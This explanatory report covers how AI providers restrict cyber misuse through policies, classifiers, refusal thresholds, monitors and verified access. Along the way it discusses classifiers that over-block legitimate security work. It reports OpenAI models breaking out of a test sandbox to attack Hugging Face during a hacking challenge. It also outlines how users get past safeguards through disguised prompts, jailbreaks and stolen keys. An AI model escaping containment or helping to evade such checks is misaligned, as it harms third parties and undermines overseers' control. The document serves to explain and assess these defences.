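# How hosted AI providers guard against cyber misuse, and how users get around the safeguards

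## How hosted models are reached, and why attack and defence look alike

Hosted AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on servers that their providers control, and users reach them over the internet. These models can write software, and a model that does this well can also find flaws in other people's software and work out how to exploit them. Cyber misuse means using that ability on systems without their owners' consent. Because providers control the servers, they can refuse requests, monitor accounts and cut users off. Attackers have responded by disguising their requests, stealing other people's access or buying access from resellers.

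Up to three kinds of company stand between a model and the person using it. The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trained the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, may serve the model to its own customers. A deployer builds a product on the model, such as a help desk or a programming tool, and offers it to others. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops Gemini and also sells access to other developers' models through its cloud business.

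### The routes to a model

A request can reach a hosted model by five main routes, which differ in who holds the account and who can read the traffic (the prompts and outputs).

| Route | Who holds the account | Who can see the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The person typing, or that person's employer, with the developer | The developer |
| API (a connection for programs) | The programmer or business that pays for the requests, with the developer | The developer |
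| Coding agent | The programmer or employer, usually with the developer | The developer, but only what the agent sends to the model |
| Cloud host | The customer, with the cloud host | The cloud host; the developer only as far as its arrangement with the host allows |
| Deployer's own app | The end user, with the deployer; the deployer, with the developer or cloud host | The deployer; the developer or cloud host sees the requests as one customer's traffic |

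Programs that use an API usually identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that the provider also uses to bill the key's owner. The provider's servers check the key but not who sent it, so anyone who gets hold of a key can use the model at the owner's expense.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A coding agent's program often runs on the user's own computer, while the model runs on the provider's servers. At each step the program sends the model a record of the task so far, including files it has opened and the results of earlier commands, and the model returns the next command. The provider can therefore see much of what the agent does, but it cannot tell from this whether a computer the agent connects to belongs to the user.

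The developer sees least when people reach the model through a deployer's app. Thousands of people may be using the app, and unless the deployer attaches an identifier to each request, the developer can't tell them apart. Only the deployer can then cut off a single bad user, because the developer can only suspend the whole app. On every route, the developer may also not be allowed to keep the traffic it sees. Some business contracts limit or rule out data retention, the storage of prompts and outputs, and without it nobody can later review what an account did.

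The way a user reaches a model can also change what a safeguard does when it is triggered. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorised actions by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. Over the API, the task stops, presumably because there may be no one available to review the action.

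### What hosting keeps and open weights give up

Whatever the route, each request runs on machines that the developer or a cloud host controls. That company can refuse the request, log it, suspend the account behind it and update the safeguards for all users at once. It can also treat accounts differently, as OpenAI does by having Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. When someone discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the provider can change the hosted system so that the old version is no longer available.

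An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but cannot control it afterwards. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with central hosting, which lets developers track use, cut off access and enforce policy. Releasing the weights removes every restriction that depends on serving the model, and a little further training on a small dataset can remove the refusals as well. Developers have no effective way to update the safeguards on copies already in circulation.

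Zhuo and colleagues also argue that access controls fail in the long run even for hosted models, since models leak and rivals reproduce them. They conclude that defenders must build their own offensive AI agents inside audited test networks. Their argument depends on how quickly attackers can find a substitute for the best hosted model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. In later tests it found a smaller gap, but warned that the results did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those figures hold, controls on a new hosted model delay attackers by some months, until they can download something comparable. Some attackers have already moved to open models.

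### One scan, two purposes

Security work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve attackers and defenders. For example, the AI Security Institute used a capable model to probe a test copy of its internal research platform, which runs in Amazon's cloud. The exercise uncovered several real problems, including a previously unnoticed configuration mistake that let malicious actors impersonate other users. The institute fixed that mistake.

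If an intruder had run the same scan on the same platform, the model would have read the same code and reported the same mistake, which the intruder would have used to impersonate someone. The two cases differ in who is asking and whether the owner has given permission, and a user can lie about both in a prompt. To check, a provider has to look outside the conversation, at proof of identity, the user's employer, or evidence that the owner authorised the test.

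Defenders and attackers use some of the same methods and tools. Zhuo and colleagues point out that security teams have long practised penetration testing and red teaming, in which they deliberately break into their own systems to learn how an attacker would do it. Defenders often prove that a flaw matters by writing a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers were using AI hacking frameworks originally designed for red teams.

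A provider that cannot tell attack from defence will sometimes help intruders and sometimes hold up the people who repair security flaws. Before Astra's release, OpenAI told users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and even long-running tasks with no obvious link to security.

### Four layers of safeguard

Providers combine four layers of safeguard:

- Policy: the written rules on what customers may and may not do with the model.
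- Refusals and classifiers: the model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, plus separate automated checks that label requests, outputs or the model's internal activity as allowed or not.
- Access control: decisions about who may use which model, including verified access, which means looser safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what security work they do.
- Monitoring: review of accounts and their traffic after the request, which can end in suspension.

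Test results for one safeguard can easily be mistaken for a measure of the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports how often Astra refuses when an adversary tries to persuade it to comply. OpenAI ran those tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in public use, and cautions that they measure only one part of the protection.

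### Misuse by a person, and models that exceed their instructions

OpenAI says a model with strong hacking skills can cause serious harm in two ways. A malicious person can use it, or the model can take actions that nobody authorised. The second has already happened. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them a hacking challenge as part of pre-release testing, and they broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems to win.

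No customer had asked for that attack, so no identity check or account ban could have prevented it. The remedies are to train the model better and contain it more tightly. OpenAI later built decoy targets into a simulation of that challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI has since added a note to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

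Cyber misuse covers only the first case, in which a person with harmful aims directs the model and the model complies. Some of the same tools work on both problems, since a monitor that reads an agent's actions can catch either. But safeguards against misuse have to deal with an adversary who can open a new account, rephrase the request or lie about its purpose.

### What is at stake in late 2026

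OpenAI ranks the dangerous capabilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in December 2023. A model reaches the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have deliberately fortified. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

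Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated "High", one level below "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. It released the model two days later, judging in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. At first, only a small group of testers was to have the most advanced security functions.

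The evidence behind the rating is uneven. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the model's training data may have included those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. In this test, Astra gained full control of the engine far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the underlying computer. These results are harder to explain by memorisation, but they still come mostly from OpenAI's assessment of its own product, though it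 also brought in an outside tester, Irregular.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added independent support on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can safely watch a model attack. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete an earlier range, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find an attack path by itself in a network that had passed a security design review and had no planted route.

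GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, got through the test network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest single run. The institute had spent five months building the network. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and they bear most directly on the second condition, which is carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal.

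According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to explore. The institute nonetheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, and plans to test the break-in and the movement inside the network separately next time.

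The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Ordinary customers therefore don't get the version the institute tested. The model can still break in, at a median price of $168 per break-in under the test conditions, but a customer who wants to use it that way has to get past the provider's safeguards first.

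## What usage policies forbid

The first safeguard is the written usage policy, and customers who break it can lose their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud host or another company's app. Customers are also responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. The cyber rules forbid, among other things, looking for or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's permission, breaking into networks, and creating malware (malicious software).

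Anthropic's usage policy has had a separate cyber section only since September 2025. According to the *Usage Policy update* (2025), Anthropic added it because agents, including its own coding tool Claude Code, were advancing quickly and brought new risks of malware creation and cyberattacks. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of its changes clarify existing rules, with new examples to fit the longer, more independent work Claude now does.

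### From a written rule to one a machine can apply

Much of the cyber section forbids acts only when they are done "without authorization". Anthropic expressly allows security testing on systems that the user owns, with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. An investigator can check for authorization by asking to see the contract, but a classifier has only the text of the session, where anyone can claim to have permission.

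Anthropic therefore needs a rule for automatic enforcement that depends less on permission. The team that writes the policy also works on model training, testing and real-time enforcement, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. For cyber requests, the company sorts activities into four categories by how useful and how dangerous they are, and trains classifiers to tell the categories apart.

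The classifiers don't always match the written policy. A penetration test that a system's owner has ordered complies with the policy, but the classifiers block it by default. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Looking for well-known flaws in a stranger's website breaks the policy, but the request may fall into a category that the classifiers often let through.

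### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published the categories when it re-released its Claude Fable 5 model. The examples describe how Anthropic intends the classifiers to behave, and it expects to revise them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, copying stolen data out of a network | Block every request |
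| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, writing exploits, moving from one computer to the next inside a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, dark-web research, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
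| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, is a clear example. High-risk dual-use work can also do great harm, but security professionals do it as part of their ordinary jobs. Anthropic says that only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish legitimate work of this kind from harmful work. It blocks all such work by default, but security professionals can apply for verified access.

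Dual-use activities are classed as high-risk or low-risk according to whether attackers or defenders usually do them. Scanning public systems helps an intruder choose a target, but Anthropic judges that low-risk activities like this tend more towards defence. Benign activities improve security and offer little or no opportunity for abuse. Anthropic prohibits writing or debugging malware, for example, but classes taking it apart to see how it works as benign.

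Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Malware analysis can be blocked even when it is classed as benign. By October 2026, the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verified access. Anthropic may have changed which work it forbids, or its classifiers may have been blocking some permitted work as a safety margin, but the effect on analysts was the same.

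Users had earlier complained about Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 of policy blocks on apparently harmless material, including exercises for teaching cybersecurity. Users had posted the reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The reports show that such blocks happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

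### Defensive work in the prohibited category

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as evading security software and copying data out of a network. For example, a company may hire a red team to find out whether an attacker could get past its intrusion detection software and copy files out, and the team has to attempt both to find out.

Anthropic prohibits evasion techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and real attackers use them so often. This reason is separate from the imbalance between attack and defence. If defenders regularly need evasion techniques, the imbalance is smaller than it is for ransomware, and the techniques look more like high-risk dual use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for other models, defines prohibited activities as almost always malicious, with little or no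 legitimate defensive use. Unlike ransomware, evasion techniques don't fit that definition.

A broad ban is still defensible for a provider that cannot tell a red team from an intruder. A blocked red team can fall back on its existing tools, but the victim of an intrusion has no such remedy. The ban becomes harder to justify once the provider can check who is asking, and Anthropic has since begun to distinguish red teams from intruders. The current version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets approved red teams imitate real attackers and develop offensive tools. Its list of activities forbidden to everyone includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and physical damage. The list does not mention evasion or data theft, but it is not exhaustive.

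### When a model may look for flaws

Finding vulnerabilities, or security flaws, is hard to categorize because it is the first step in both fixing and exploiting them. Anthropic counts a request as low-risk dual use if other widely available models could find the same flaw. Otherwise, it calls the request "high-uplift" vulnerability finding and aims to block it. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it.

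Blocking one model from finding a flaw barely slows attackers if many other models can find it, but it does stop that model's users from finding and fixing the flaw. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, however, an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic starts from a long-held view in the security community, which it says the US government shares, that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation, because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or a security patch.

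Under this comparison, the boundary moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have helped an attacker a great deal, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new, because the flaw is well known and scanners already detect it. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by some months, so a newly blocked kind of vulnerability search might stay blocked for about that long, or less if rival hosted models catch up sooner.

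The test is hard to apply to a single request because nobody knows before the search which flaw the model will find, or whether another model would have found it. In practice, Anthropic aims to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, and a classifier can try to estimate that complexity from the request. The test also depends on what counts as widely available. A rival's hosted model may be able to find a flaw but refuse to look for it, in which case attackers don't really have that ability. And if several developers adopted the same test, one permissive release could loosen the rules for all of them.

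Providers may also tighten their rules as models improve. On 8 December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the company banned the use of Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The company's reason was that advanced models are quickly getting better at mathematics. The accompanying safeguards apply even to verified security professionals. Users may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code. Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but warns that it may block some legitimate research in number theory and in the design of new encryption.

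### What falls outside the cyber rules

Anthropic leaves several related activities out of its cyber classifiers:

- fraud and scams that involve no malware or other hacking
- cheating in games and modifying them
- web scraping (automatic copying of web pages), solving captchas and automated purchasing
- general financial and cryptocurrency crime, including theft from digital wallets.

An activity that the cyber classifiers leave out may still be forbidden. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities and considers others harmless. A separate section of the usage policy bans fraud, phishing, and getting around the safeguards or terms of other online services. The controls on a phishing email therefore depend on its purpose. An email that delivers malware belongs to the prohibited cyber category, while one that only tricks someone into sending money counts as fraud. The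 cyber classifiers also leave out prompts that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, which Anthropic publishes itself.

### How other providers word their rules

Other providers' cyber clauses are much shorter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also hosts its models, sets out its rules in its *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in March.

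| Provider | What the cyber clauses forbid | Authorised testing of others' systems | Testing the provider's own safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A detailed list, mostly of acts without the owner's authorisation | Expressly allowed if lawful | Only with Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| OpenAI | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system or property | Not mentioned; OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case | No unsolicited safety testing and no circumvention of safeguards |
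| Google | Content that facilitates phishing, malware, or harm to infrastructure or services | Not mentioned; Google may make exceptions, for example for science or public benefit | No manipulating the model to get around its safety filters |
| DeepSeek | Instructions for crimes, intrusion, and malicious programs | Not mentioned, though some bans apply only to acts "without permission" | No attacks on its models or systems |

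All four companies forbid attacks on other people's systems and on the companies' own, but they define the offence differently. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the owner gave permission. OpenAI forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach" of another's system, including malicious or abusive cyber activity. Google's policy refers to generating or distributing content, which fits a chatbot that writes a phishing email better than an agent that breaks into a network by itself, although the policy also covers harm to other people's infrastructure. Google named phishing and malware when it rewrote the policy, but according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the rewrite added no new rules and did not change enforcement.

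DeepSeek bans network intrusion as part of a list of activities that endanger its own service. One item on the list covers entering other people's computer systems without permission and altering data there. It is less clear whether the ban on unauthorised vulnerability scanning protects anyone except DeepSeek. DeepSeek's general bans on illegal use and on instructions for crimes cover some of what this list leaves out. Its *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which govern access through the API, add no list of forbidden cyber activities. They describe the service as neutral technology whose purpose DeepSeek cannot determine, and make the businesses that build on it responsible for how their users behave.

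OpenAI's policy has a single line on hacking, but the public version of Astra still refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI draws finer distinctions in the documents for Daybreak, its verified-access programme, which list code review, patching and general defence as uses of its standard models and separately describe authorised offensive testing, such as penetration testing and exploit development. In practice, this is close to Anthropic's division between benign and high-risk dual-use work.

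Only Anthropic's policy directly addresses whether a penetration tester with a signed contract may use its models. Under OpenAI's wording, a tester could argue that a test ordered by the system's owner is not a breach, and DeepSeek's phrase "without permission" supports a similar argument. A tester using Google's models would have to rely on exceptions that Google may choose to make.

That contract gives the tester no right to probe the AI model itself. Anthropic treats a jailbreak attempt without its prior authorisation as abuse of its platform, even if the person only wants to report a weakness. Google's general terms of service, as quoted by the archive ConductAtlas, forbid jailbreaking except as part of Google's own safety and bug testing programmes.

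## Refusals and classifiers at the moment of a request

Providers enforce their written policies automatically on each request, through the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers. All of these checks miss some attacks and block some honest work, and making them stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Because attackers send so few of the requests, most of those that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless.

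### The order of the checks

If someone without verified access asks GPT-6 Astra to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server, the first obstacle is the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that its safety policy disallows, and included attempted jailbreaks in the training so that the model would still refuse when users tried them. An agent can also do harm through the commands it runs, even when its written replies look harmless. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also trained its models on simulated agent tasks, some built from real cyber-related traffic.

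If the model starts to comply, other checks can still stop the response. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation, but only to decide whether they concern cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, which OpenAI guards in the same way. Anything it flags goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk one. OpenAI can therefore run the more expensive check only on relevant conversations.

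The reasoner also enforces limits beyond the model's trained refusals. For users without verified access, it restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws and the chaining of several exploits into one attack.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model. These classifiers check activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it generates text, for patterns that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the response; otherwise, the text resumes.

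Activation classifiers may be harder to evade than checks on wording, because an attacker can rephrase a request but has less direct control over what happens inside the model. They also take more upkeep, since activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 also combine trained refusals with classifiers on requests and outputs. They grew out of an earlier system, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), that checked inputs and outputs in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Real-time classifiers must work without slowing the conversation or using too much computing power. Anthropic noted that the classifiers it runs later, on stored conversations, can be more accurate because they don't face those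 limits.

### What the user gets back

Most requests get an ordinary answer. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model may give a partial one. For the web server, it might explain the type of flaw and how to patch it, but leave out the exploit. A response passes OpenAI's safety tests if nothing in it breaks the policy, so a safe partial answer scores as well as a refusal.

If a classifier blocks a response, the user may get nothing. With Fable 5, when the classifiers flag a request, Anthropic instead passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. A programmer whose debugging question set off the classifier by mistake still gets help, while an attacker reaches only a weaker model that has its own safeguards.

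A block can stop an agent halfway through a task. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can do the same, but it runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can therefore occur before the monitor intervenes.

### The safety margin as a choice of threshold

A classifier in effect scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but interrupts more honest users. The best setting depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, letting a harmful request through costs *M*, and blocking a harmless one costs *F*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words when:

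*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a provider might knowingly block requests that are almost certainly harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the wider safety margin on Fable 5 as a deliberate choice of this kind. Both harms in the formula had changed. A missed attack could do more damage because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above every other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. The fallback to Opus 4.8 made a wrongful block less harmful.

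Anthropic could also have kept the model from the public, as it did in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software. Instead, it accepted blocking more harmless requests so that everyone could use the model's other abilities. SC Media found that security researchers' public reports appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning that Fable would block some harmless work.

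The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If that behaviour lies inside the margin, the attacker gets an answer that the classifier had blocked as a precaution and that was probably harmless. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor ones like this. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the industry had no agreed scale for grading jailbreaks at the time.

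Even so, Anthropic tightened the classifiers after researchers at Amazon reported one such technique. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards show a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two systems differ in more than their thresholds, so stricter thresholds may not explain the whole difference.

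Providers can scale back broad blocking after launch. At first, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had expected many false positives but chose broad blocking because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's.

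Raising the threshold would also reduce blocks, but it would let more attacks through. Classifiers can block less without weakening protection only if they get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.2 implies that they did. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests, so the underlying models had not become safer to leave unguarded.

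### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

The share of requests that are malicious, known as the base rate, strongly affects how often a block is correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
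| Blocked | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier stops 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests, but it also blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct:

precision = malicious requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

Here that is 950 ÷ 100,940, or about 0.9%. To try other assumptions, let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). Then:

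precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Even if the classifier blocked all 1,000 malicious requests, precision would still be only about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to almost 9%.

The classifier is still useful despite its low precision, because it stops 95% of the attacks. But a single block is very weak evidence against the sender. If each request came from a different person, a provider that banned users after one block would ban about 105 harmless users for every malicious one.

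A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the system blocks a request only if another classifier, with the same error rates, also flags it. If the two classifiers make mistakes independently, the system blocks about 900 malicious requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of its blocks are then correct, but it catches about 90% of attacks instead of 95%. OpenAI's combination of a topic classifier and a safety reasoner works on this principle.

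Different safeguards rarely make independent mistakes. Two classifiers may both miss an attack that looks like ordinary debugging, and both may flag an innocent question full of hacking terms. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors are less likely to coincide.

### Reading a published block rate

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes every session in which a classifier triggered, whether rightly or wrongly, and covers biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model) as well as cybersecurity. A practitioner later quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook it for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

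The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fall. The same practitioner had found in testing that legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards far more often, including prompts with everyday terms such as CVE, the standard label for a published flaw. Both observations can be true, because if security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted half of it, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point.

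It is also unclear what should count as a false positive. In the worked example, a block is wrong if the person meant no harm. Providers often judge a block by the type of activity instead. In OpenAI's test of how much legitimate security work its models complete, Astra without verified access completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits and 7.4% of requests for red-team work. Honest professionals do both kinds of work, but OpenAI reserves them for verified users, so it would regard most of those refusals as correct.

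### What OpenAI's jailbreak test measures

In OpenAI's most prominent safeguard result, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, graders rate responses from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). The last column below shows the scores on chat conversations from real use. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models in Astra's family.

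| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused (95% confidence interval) | Safety score on real chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% (51.9–62.1) | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 0.983 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 0.970 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) | 0.957 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) | 0.951 |

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI had AI attackers write a fixed set of prompts to get past its earlier models. As OpenAI points out, those models were therefore bound to do badly, so the gap between 59% and 91.5% partly reflects the choice of prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar ones. The confidence intervals are far apart, so Astra is better at resisting this set of attacks. On real chats, it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the difference may be too small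 to matter.

The 8.5% figure is the share of prompts that succeeded, and an attacker's chance of success in public use could be lower or higher. It could be lower because the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, which this test left out. It could be higher because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also has a more demanding test in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra improved on its predecessors in that test too.

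A high refusal rate can also come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. OpenAI warns that this may be true of some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores. A model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless, so a refusal rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5 are not directly comparable because the company tested different parts of its safeguards. In one set of cyber tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. This is strong evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse with published techniques, but weaker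 evidence that they would stop an attacker who invents a new technique or spreads the work over a long conversation.

Results can also change when a provider adjusts its thresholds. In its 2025 report on weapons safeguards, Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it had tested most heavily were larger than the ones it deployed and were set to tolerate more false positives. The deployed versions might therefore be easier to get past.

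### Stricter refusals for riskier accounts

OpenAI trained Astra to apply a second, stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. For these accounts, OpenAI has also given the monitoring system more context than the latest exchange.

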